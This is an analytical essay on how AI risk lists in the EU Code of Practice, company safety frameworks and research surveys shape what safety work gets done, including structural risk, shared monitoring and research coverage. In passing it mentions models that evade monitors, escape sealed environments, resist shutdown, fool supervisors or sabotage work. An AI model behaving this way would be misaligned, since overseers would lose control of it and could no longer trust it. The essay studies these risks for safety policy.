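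A company that adds a risk has to evaluate it, model how it could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The company decides whether a fifth risk exists and would have to pay for testing it, so it has a reason not to add one.

The measurement rules are also stricter for the named risks. For each of the four, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The drafters require open-ended testing, meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, but a company does this testing as part of its analysis of a risk it has already identified.

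Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly overlap with the Code's list. Both set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections.

| Risk | EU Code | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named, with two thresholds |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | No separate threshold |
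| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | No separate threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Named, but exploratory | No separate threshold |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Named | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Named | Named |

A gap in the last column doesn't show that Anthropic ignores a risk. Anthropic writes that its policy is for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it will address further legal requirements in separate documents. But neither company's framework has a threshold for privacy, discrimination or mental health, which are all among the Code's examples. Someone who knew the field only through these frameworks would probably think AI safety was mostly about weapons, hacking and models that escape control.

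### How persuasion left a list and came back

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, from late 2023, had four: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counted as relevant only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion could have failed any of these criteria, so OpenAI didn't necessarily drop it for being hard to measure. But a rule that dangers must be measurable tends to reinforce itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing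 safeguards". A danger without mature evaluations stays off the list, which gives the company less reason to develop them. OpenAI did reduce this problem by creating a second group of research categories for risks that are less well understood.

Three months later, the EU Code made manipulation one of its four named risks. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported, though the timing doesn't show that the Code caused this. The connection is clearer at OpenAI, which wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and a California law. That framework covers the same four risks as the Code.

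For three of them, OpenAI describes three tiers each, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It gives no worked-out tiers for manipulation, calling its approach exploratory and arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That could well be right, since an influence campaign may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. This approach also means that the Code has put manipulation back on a list at OpenAI without yet producing a way to measure it.

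OpenAI's categories may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

### One technique under four risks

Risk lists also make it hard to see how much work goes into a technique that addresses several risks. One such technique is monitoring, in which a monitor, often another AI model, reads the main model's outputs and flags anything suspicious. The company can then block the output or have a person look at it.

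A list of risks can scatter a single method across several entries. Google lists "monitoring and analysis" among its safeguards against misuse and "monitoring and escalation" among those against misalignment. Anthropic's table includes quick detection of users who break the rules in the row on known chemical and biological weapons, monitoring of models inside the company in the row on misaligned systems, and a plan to log all critical AI development work in the row on automated research. The MIT repository has no place for monitoring because it isn't a risk. The European Commission puts monitoring on a separate list of mitigations, without tying it to any one risk.

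Some of this scattering has good reasons. Monitoring for misuse targets outsiders with bad intentions, while monitoring for misalignment also has to cover the company's internal use of its models, and the model may try to avoid detection. But the two can share a lot, such as the system that stores the outputs and the staff who review the alerts. Monitoring can also add a lot of computation. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

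A list of risks can hide the value of work that addresses several of them. In an invented example, a shared monitoring system costs $8 million a year, plus $1 million for each risk it has to recognise, so covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment costs $12 million. A funder thinks monitoring is worth $4 million a year against each risk, or $16 million in total. Working from a risk list alone, the funder might compare that $4 million with the $9 million cost of covering a single risk and reject the system.

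If the funder has a separate budget for each risk, the person in charge of cyberattacks will compare $4 million of benefit with $9 million of cost, for the whole shared system plus one detector, and reject the system. The people in charge of the other three risks will do the same, although covering all four risks would provide $16 million of benefit for $12 million.

If the monitoring system already exists, the funder may misjudge how much money it receives. Entering its full $12 million cost under each of the four risks gives a total of $48 million, which makes monitoring look very well funded. Splitting the cost equally gives $3 million per risk, which makes monitoring look like a minor item under each one. A funder who then stopped covering manipulation would expect to save $3 million but would save only $1 million.

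The list would also make protection look stronger than it is, because the same safeguard is listed for all four risks and could fail for all of them at once.

Companies can present their work in other ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, goes through the stages of a model's life. It puts close monitoring under internal deployment and covers misuse and misalignment together under external deployment.

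### Research that names no harm

Some research is even harder to place because it isn't about a particular harm. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems learn from examples, including when what they learn will carry over to new cases. A better theory might help developers predict whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. This would matter for many kinds of failure, but the MIT repository has no entry for learning theory, since the lack of a theory doesn't directly hurt anyone.

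A risk list can include missing knowledge by describing it as a danger. Two of the repository's 24 subdomains, for example, are "lack of transparency or interpretability" and "lack of capability or robustness". Someone could add "lack of learning theory" or "lack of forecasts" in the same way, but the list would gradually turn into a list of methods. It would also mix harms, such as fraud, with conditions that make many harms harder to notice or prevent, such as poor interpretability.

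Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about how organisations assess risk, and about sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. This is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but they also recommend their database as a guide to research priorities, and it has no category for research on how to assess risks. A funder who allocated money by subdomain could easily forget to fund that research.

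The EU Code gives forecasting more room, though mainly in a supporting role. The European Commission lists forecasts of general trends, such as computing use, as one way to gather information about a risk. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of any risk they have divided into tiers. This is useful but narrower than asking what AI will be able to do in three years and which risks that might create.

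The experts who led the drafting saw a similar gap at the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that watching for developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there and recommended a foresight unit. They blamed a small staff and constant urgent deadlines, not the list of risks. Still, work on a named risk is more likely to have a deadline than general monitoring is, so the monitoring will probably be postponed first.

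### Why keep a list of risks?

Someone who proposes work on learning theory should be able to explain, at least roughly, how it would reduce harm. A list of risks makes it harder to skip that explanation. If a funder had asked early on how sparse autoencoders would reduce harm, Nanda's team might have tried them on specific tasks sooner. Funders shouldn't require a very precise explanation, though, or they will reject most basic research.

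The other big advantage of a risk list is that it can reveal risks nobody is working on. Neil Thompson, one of the repository's creators, described it as a checklist in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. If everyone concentrated on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance, he said, people should notice and do something about it. A company's reviewers can go through the 24 subdomains, even though they are imperfect, and find risks they have never discussed.

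A list of risks doesn't show which gaps matter most. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. The MIT group has, however, separately surveyed experts about severity and mapped which risks governance documents cover. Without such information, a manager might divide attention equally among 24 subdomains, which would probably be worse than concentrating on a few well-chosen ones.

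A list can also commit a company to act before it knows which model will cause trouble. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since its first framework. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. Without a threshold, staff who wanted those safeguards would have had to argue for them while a valuable product waited for release. OpenAI's published frameworks had no threshold for a model's ability to manipulate people, so an equally large jump in that ability would not have crossed one.

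## Why is structural risk so often named and then set aside?

A risk-based list can include a danger that nobody then works on. Structural risk is probably the best example. In April 2025 Google DeepMind made it one of four risk areas in its plan for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. The plan is more than a hundred pages long and covers structural risk in about one page before setting it aside. The reasons given are fairly good, but they rely on somebody else working on the risk.

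### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

The idea of structural risk from AI comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argue that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, either a person with bad intentions or a system that malfunctioned. People then look for remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for whoever was to blame, even though the chain of causes is often much longer.

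One of their examples is Europe's railways, which on a prominent account helped to cause the First World War. Mobilising an army by rail meant following interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and commit everything at once, without knowing what the others would do. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to enormous harm even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

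Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural causes by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. To prevent misuse, one might change a malicious person's motives or reduce their access, and to prevent an accident, one might make an engineer more careful. When the cause is structural, either change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off.

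AI could create such conditions in nuclear strategy. Deterrence works only if each country could still retaliate after a surprise attack. AI might improve data collection and analysis enough for a rival to find the submarines and missiles that make retaliation possible. A government that feared this might strike early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is, but they see similar mechanisms in cyber conflict, monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy.

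Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

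Most remedies for such pressures are political. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority can do that between countries, so states would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. States have sometimes done this, as with the Montreal Protocol. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the work, since many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

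### A category, or a way of looking at risks?

The Uber crash is hard to classify as a structural risk. If a harm is structural only when changing one person's behavior would not have prevented it, the crash may not qualify, because one engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved the pedestrian. But the pressure on the team would have remained and could have led to a different shortcut.

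Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, avoid this problem by treating structure mainly as a perspective. An analyst can examine any risk for incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. The crash would then count as an accident with structural causes. On this view, it is useful to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

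They do think the perspective brings out two interesting groups of risks. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the crash, or a gradual loss of control in which people hand more and more decisions to AI because anyone who refuses can't compete. The second is harms that hardly look like AI risks, such as a nuclear war that AI made more likely. Malice or incompetence plays a part in some of these cases, but the gradual loss of control can happen without either.

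*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) recommends that post as a primer but makes the kind of claim the post warns about. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, is structural, like climate change. Krueger argues that without regulation, companies will deploy AI recklessly because other people bear much of the risk. Krueger objects to "accident" because it makes the result sound unforeseeable when the danger was obvious, and to "misuse" because it suggests a villain. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some extra risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

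Several AI safety researchers disagreed in the comments. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind plan, thought that "accident" does assign blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

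Steven Byrnes couldn't tell how much of the dispute was about a word and how much was about what will happen. Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes and one whose makers wanted it to. Newcomers tend to assume that any warning is about the second kind. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries each use AI to win a war and the fighting wipes out humanity, both AIs may have done what their designers intended, and neither country has to be a villain.

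A commenter called zeshen defended the categories on practical grounds, using an analogy to guns. Someone may die because an actor mistook a real gun for a prop, or in a school shooting, or in a war. Safety protocols help prevent the first kind of death, laws and security the second, and diplomacy the third. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns. That may be so, but zeshen was sorting harms by what would prevent them, and Google DeepMind did the same two years later.

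The *Clarifications* post uses terms that one of its writers later lost some enthusiasm for. In a comment, this writer said that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture. The writer added that someone could label each risk by whichever contributed "mostly", but it's unclear what "mostly" means, and the labels may cause more confusion than they are worth. Another comment proposed the grades of fault that lawyers use, which run from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Those grades would settle much of the dispute about blame, but they measure one person's fault at a time, so they don't help much with harm that a thousand people each contributed to slightly.

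Treating structure as a perspective on risk is more accurate than treating it as a category of risk, but it makes the work harder to assign. A company can give a category to a team, while a perspective that every team is supposed to adopt can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

### How Google DeepMind drew its four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, deal only with severe harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define this loosely as harm on a scale that matters for humanity as a whole. They group together routes to harm that similar mitigations can address, so they classify risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions rather than by whether the harm involves hacking or a pathogen. Stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI.

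| Risk area | How the harm arises | What the plan does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | Covers it: keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Covers it: train the system better, and limit the damage if that fails |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | Leaves it out: ordinary safety engineering should be enough |
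| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Leaves it out: each risk needs its own approach, often with new norms or institutions |

Shah and colleagues list areas of risk but draw the boundaries between them by method. The first International AI Safety Report treated loss of control as one subject with three forms, which Shah and colleagues divide among their areas. They class it as misuse if somebody deliberately sets an AI loose, and as misalignment if an AI escapes against its makers' wishes. In the third form, people slowly stop exercising control, for instance by leaving political and economic decisions to AI. Shah and colleagues class this as structural and leave it out, so their plan has measures against only two of the three forms.

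Mistakes and structural risks are missing for different reasons. When an AI makes a mistake, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so Shah and colleagues expect testing and similar practices to work about as well as they do for human error. They suggest making systems more capable, keeping them away from decisions with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect, and deploying them in stages. They think a mistake could still be catastrophic in two settings: an AI doing scientific research might develop a terrible technology without realising it, and armed forces might deploy unreliable AI because they are competing with each other.

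Structural risks are a much bigger group. Addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. The plan's examples include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, growing inequality, dictatorships that surveillance makes permanent, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious. No single technique could deal with most of these.

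Shah and colleagues write that the areas in their scheme are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and that real cases will often be mixtures, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. Some of their techniques should also help with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train models towards almost any target, governments could require models to meet even loosely worded standards. Shah and colleagues also consider governance at least as important as the technical work.

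The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), made the plan sound broader than it is. It described a "systematic and comprehensive approach" that explored all four areas "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". Anyone who read only the announcement would probably assume that the plan covered structural risks more briefly, but the plan puts them out of scope. The announcement also replaced "mistakes" with "accidents", the word Krueger had complained about.

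### Is this a fair division of labour?

Setting structural risk aside is largely sensible for a team of engineers, because they know how to train and test models and most have no special knowledge of arms control or labour law. There is also good reason not to want an AI company to write the norms for its own industry, since it could profit from weak ones.

The argument that structural risks need bespoke approaches is less convincing. Shah and colleagues treat monitoring as one kind of mitigation, even though monitoring for help with bioweapons differs in its details from monitoring for help with hacking. Liability and inspections could be grouped in the same way, since they apply to several structural risks. There are also general ways to study these risks. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes mapping the chains of cause and effect, simulating them, and playing them out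 in games to prepare officials. None of this would remove a risk by itself, but neither does threat modelling, which is part of the plan's work on misuse.

Still, inspections won't help people who feel useless because AI has taken over their work, so structural risks are more varied than misuse. They are partly a leftover category, because the plan groups risks by shared mitigations and these risks don't share any.

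Shah and colleagues also distinguish structural risks by their pace. The causes build up slowly, so in principle people have plenty of time to counteract them. But their plan also assumes that AI may start to accelerate AI research, which could leave people very little time to notice new problems and react, and treaties and regulators tend to take years. Slow causes can also produce sudden harm, as in a nuclear crisis.

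Elsewhere the plan sorts risks into those to work on now and those to defer until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. It defers superintelligence, which is reasonable because nobody knows what it would be able to do. Competition between developers doesn't belong in the deferred group because it already exists, and Shah and colleagues themselves warn that it can make one company's restraint ineffective.

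The most serious problem is that the work inside the plan depends on the work outside it. Shah and colleagues point out that if one developer adds safeguards and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the less secure system. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has the same problem, because Google may consider what is already public when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If other models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

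That is a reasonable argument for one company, but it can go wrong when two companies use it. In an invented example, attackers do 100 units of harm if either of two equally capable models lacks safeguards, and 10 units if both have them. Safeguards cost each company the equivalent of 20 units. A company that adds them prevents 90 units of harm if its rival also has them, and none if its rival doesn't.

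Both companies could therefore go without safeguards for years, each correctly arguing that its own model makes no difference, although together they could prevent 90 units of harm at a cost of 40. A more effective safeguard on one model wouldn't help, because attackers would just use the other. The companies need an agreement, or a rule that binds them both. Google acknowledges that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

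The plan leaves mistakes to safety engineering, which prevents them only if people use it. Structural pressures can lead people to skip it, and the plan leaves those out too. Uber's car had a working emergency brake, but people under pressure from competitors and their own management switched it off. One car crash is far below the plan's threshold for severe harm, but the same pattern could occur in the military with much higher stakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

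### Who takes up the rest?

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks to "future work" without naming anyone to do it. Dragan and colleagues hope for a coordinated international approach to governance, and mention work with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The framework leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility practices. Google's (2026) update on those practices describes policies on child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, which control what a model produces and have little to do with races between companies.

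Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' main safety policies, has a threshold for harm that comes from competition between developers. Either company may address societal harms in other documents, but the policies that can delay a release are about what a model can do.

The format of frontier AI safety policies partly explains why structural risk is set aside. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy and identifies capability thresholds as a common component. A company can test a single model against such a threshold. Shah and colleagues explain that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model can be enough to assess it. Assessing a structural risk requires looking at the world around the model, since no test of a single model would show,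 for example, that three companies had all halved their testing time.

An outside body, most obviously a government, could watch for that. But as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019, the authority to act is weakest between countries, where some of the largest risks arise. They thought this was a reason to start early, "at a time of relative calm". A developer can't supply that authority, but even without a theory of structural risk or a new institution, it could do smaller things, such as telling regulators when commercial pressure has shortened its testing.

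### Has Google DeepMind widened its scope?

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 plan "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". They were writing on behalf of the main group at Google DeepMind that works on technical approaches to existential risk.

The Frontier Safety Framework now mentions structural risks, but only as something that a model's ability to do AI research might make worse, and it gives them no domain of their own. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the six changes in version 3.1, from April 2026, and reports that it was still the newest version in September. The changes include a lower tier of warning levels and stricter security, but none adds a structural domain.

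One of the framework's thresholds comes close to addressing structural risk. A model reaches it when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google worries that the theft of such a model could affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, so it recommends strong security for the model's weights. Its other safeguards include monitoring, auditing and alignment training. These measures could stop a thief from using the model to speed up AI development, or stop the model from sabotaging its work. They wouldn't stop Google from causing the same acceleration by using the model itself.

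Google does at least measure whether AI research is accelerating. The main risk assessments in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The loss of control assessment found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that the research had not significantly accelerated from end to end.

Other researchers at Google DeepMind have taken up one part of structural risk. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published eight months after the plan, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of less capable AI agents with complementary skills. Making each agent safe would then not be enough. They propose virtual economies, wholly or partly sealed off from the outside world, in which agents deal with one another under market rules. Audits, reputations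 and oversight would limit the risks the agents create together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the related argument that agents which are each aligned can still take part in harmful collective behaviour.

Funding has followed, with Google DeepMind and several partners announcing a $10 million call in June in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have made progress on getting AI systems to cooperate more reliably, but nobody has yet applied those techniques to the most advanced models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, one participant expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and the patterns they produce.

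All of this work is about interactions between AI agents, which engineers can simulate and redesign. Better market rules for agents might prevent something like the Flash Crash of 2010, but they would not stop two AI companies from cutting safety testing to release first, because the people who make those decisions aren't part of the simulated market.

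## What shows up when methods and risks are put in one table?

A table of methods against risks would show whether anyone is working on the incentives of AI companies as well as on the interactions of AI agents. Nobody seems to have published such a table for the whole field. Several groups have built parts of one, but they counted different things, including research agendas, papers, test questions and laws.

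### Seventy agendas and thirteen problems

The most detailed attempt to combine the two for technical research is an annual survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition covers about 70 research agendas, or lines of work that share an aim or a method. It groups them mostly by type of solution and tags each one with the problems it would help with if it succeeded.

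The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by a researcher who writes as davidad. It explains how a proposal called Safeguarded AI would handle 13 problems, most of them about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Under the proposal, people would keep a very powerful AI in a sealed environment and take only plans from it, each with a proof that the plan meets a safety specification.

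Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each problem. The last column below summarises davidad's answers.

| Problem | Agendas | Answer in davidad's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalize badly to new situations | 29 | Prove limits on the chance of failure in situations nobody has tested |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 | Have people audit formal specifications instead of judging plans by their apparent results |
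| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Specify the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 | Mathematically verify the computing environment |
| Agents with very different goals all have reason to seek power | 8 | Set limited tasks and penalise large changes to the world |
| An AI in a sealed environment might escape | 8 | Limit the complexity of its plans and physical access to the hardware |
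| An agent with a goal has reason to resist correction or shutdown | 6 | Build in a shutdown timer |
| Decisive action against catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 | Bargain over specifications from all parties |
| People can't bargain as equals with superintelligences | 3 | Keep the AI sealed and take only plans from it |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 | Don't rely on them |
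| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Limit computing power worldwide and monitor compliance |
| Decisive action against catastrophe requires dangerous capabilities | 1 | Agree on objectives internationally and control the hardware |
| Decisive action against catastrophe requires plans too complex to understand | 0 | Have people check the specification and software check the plan |

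The counts add up to 128, or a little under two tags per agenda. The top three problems account for 79 (62%), while an even spread would give three problems about 30. The bottom five account for only 10. The problem tagged in six agendas is usually called corrigibility, the property of accepting correction.

The tags are the reviewers' "best guess" and assume that an agenda succeeds, so an agenda that is unlikely to work counts as much as one that probably will. Agendas also differ greatly in size. The reviewers contrast Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits with "iterative alignment", a huge body of work with no leader, yet each agenda adds one to a problem's count. The six agendas on corrigibility could involve more people than the eight on escape, or far fewer. If someone else did the tagging, the gap between 24 and 6 would probably remain, but the order of the problems with 0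 to 4 agendas might change.

The review also leaves out misuse, policy, strategy and indirect risk, and this affects some problems more than others. Davidad's answer to two of the least covered problems is mostly political. Someone negotiating worldwide limits on computing power would be working on the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe system first, but wouldn't appear in the review. So we can't conclude from the counts of 1 and 3 that few people work on these problems.

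The zero is the strangest number in the table because the review describes this problem as plans that may be too complex for humans to verify directly, which is close to what scalable oversight is meant to solve. Debate, for example, could be listed under this problem or under the fooling of human supervisors, which has 26 agendas. The review may reserve the heading for decisive actions against catastrophe, as in davidad's wording. On a looser reading, some existing agendas would fall under it.

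All 13 problems also come from what the review calls the "orthodox" view of the field. Researchers who doubt that anyone will need to take a single decisive action have little reason to work on the problems such an action would raise.

### What do safety papers cover?

Counts of papers also show that safety research is concentrated in a few topics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

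Of the papers, 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (getting useful work safely out of an AI that may be working against its operators). That is surprisingly few, because these topics address some of the dangers people most often cite when they argue for AI safety research.

The figure is also probably too low, because each paper was assigned one main topic from a list that mixes methods with risks. A paper that used interpretability to catch a scheming model could easily be counted under interpretability and not under scheming, whereas a cross-table would record both. The sample also contains only conference papers, so it misses safety research that appears only on company websites and forums, which the Shallow Review did search.

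Silva was mainly interested in race. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned it, and none named Black communities. The low count is partly a result of the definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics, so Silva also checked the language of each abstract. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. Safety methods contributed to that harm, but a table with only catastrophic risks as columns would have no place for it.

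Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers by both risk and method. They found the papers in a November 2023 search, so their results are a historical baseline. The largest risk category was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by messy or unusual data, and the largest method category was new algorithms tested on data. The smallest risk category was "undesirable behavior", which includes corrigibility.

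Corrigibility therefore has a low count in both this study and the Shallow Review. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forum posts, which they note are central to how some safety communities discuss such topics. Their categories also overlap. Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, appears under both undesirable behaviour and "lack of control enforcement", so the rarity of the first category depends partly on how much they put in the second.

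Harms from products already in use also get little attention. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright.

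Those areas accounted for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. The gap was widest for misinformation, with 53 university papers and 8 company papers, after adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution. The universities published about two and a half times as many papers overall, so the companies published less on this topic even relative to their total output. On behavioural risks, such as persuasion and flattery, the universities had 16 papers and the companies had 6.

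These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, so they don't mean that 96% of corporate safety research ignores real-world harm. Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. The medical terms listed are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so an abstract that mentioned only patients might not count. Companies may also study harms from their products without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues think they have commercial reasons to withhold them.

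### Benchmarks and the limits of a full cell

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models, show how a zero can depend on the sample. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code of Practice treats as sources of systemic risk. A language model sorted the questions, and the team validated its sorting on 597 questions that people had labelled.

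On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% to unreliable performance. They had no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research.

But the team used only six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. One of them, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the total. A multiple-choice question can't show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. To test that, someone has to give the model a computer and see what it does. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, so the zeros do show that scores on these popular tests reveal almost nothing about loss of control.

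*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines tests for AI systems that take actions. It rates their coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high, of multi-agent risks as high, and of risks to the surrounding environment and ecosystem as low. A regulator who read only the 2025 study might pay for tests that already exist in some form.

A full cell can mislead too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity. A model that gives a rude answer once in a hundred tries gets the same 99% score as one that gives bomb-making instructions equally often.

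A better cross-table would record how good the evidence is in each cell. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for people under 18, does this. It uses the 23 mitigation subcategories from Saeri and colleagues, links each family of countermeasures to the risks it addresses, and records whether researchers have only proposed a countermeasure, have designed or built it, or have evaluated it. With such a table, readers could tell a cell with 20 untested proposals from a cell with two tested ones.

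### Which risks do laws and policies address?

Laws and standards could fill the governance row that technical surveys leave out. CSET maintains AGORA, a collection of documents about AI. CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 of them on how well they cover each of the 24 subdomains in MIT's risk taxonomy. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a snapshot from 23 March 2026. These are the five subdomains that the most documents cover and the five that the fewest cover.

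| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Addressing several of the least covered risks would require changing markets or institutions rather than a model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the pattern of coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debates, whether legal or technical frameworks exist for it, and how directly it matches established regulatory concepts.

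The collection is mostly English-language proposals from the United States government, mainly at the federal level. We can learn little from it about priorities in China or Brazil, and many of the documents may never become law. The language model also tended to overrate coverage in documents that used governance language, which could have inflated the count for governance failure in particular, since almost any bill on AI contains such language. A systematic validation study was still under way when MIT published the map. The pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

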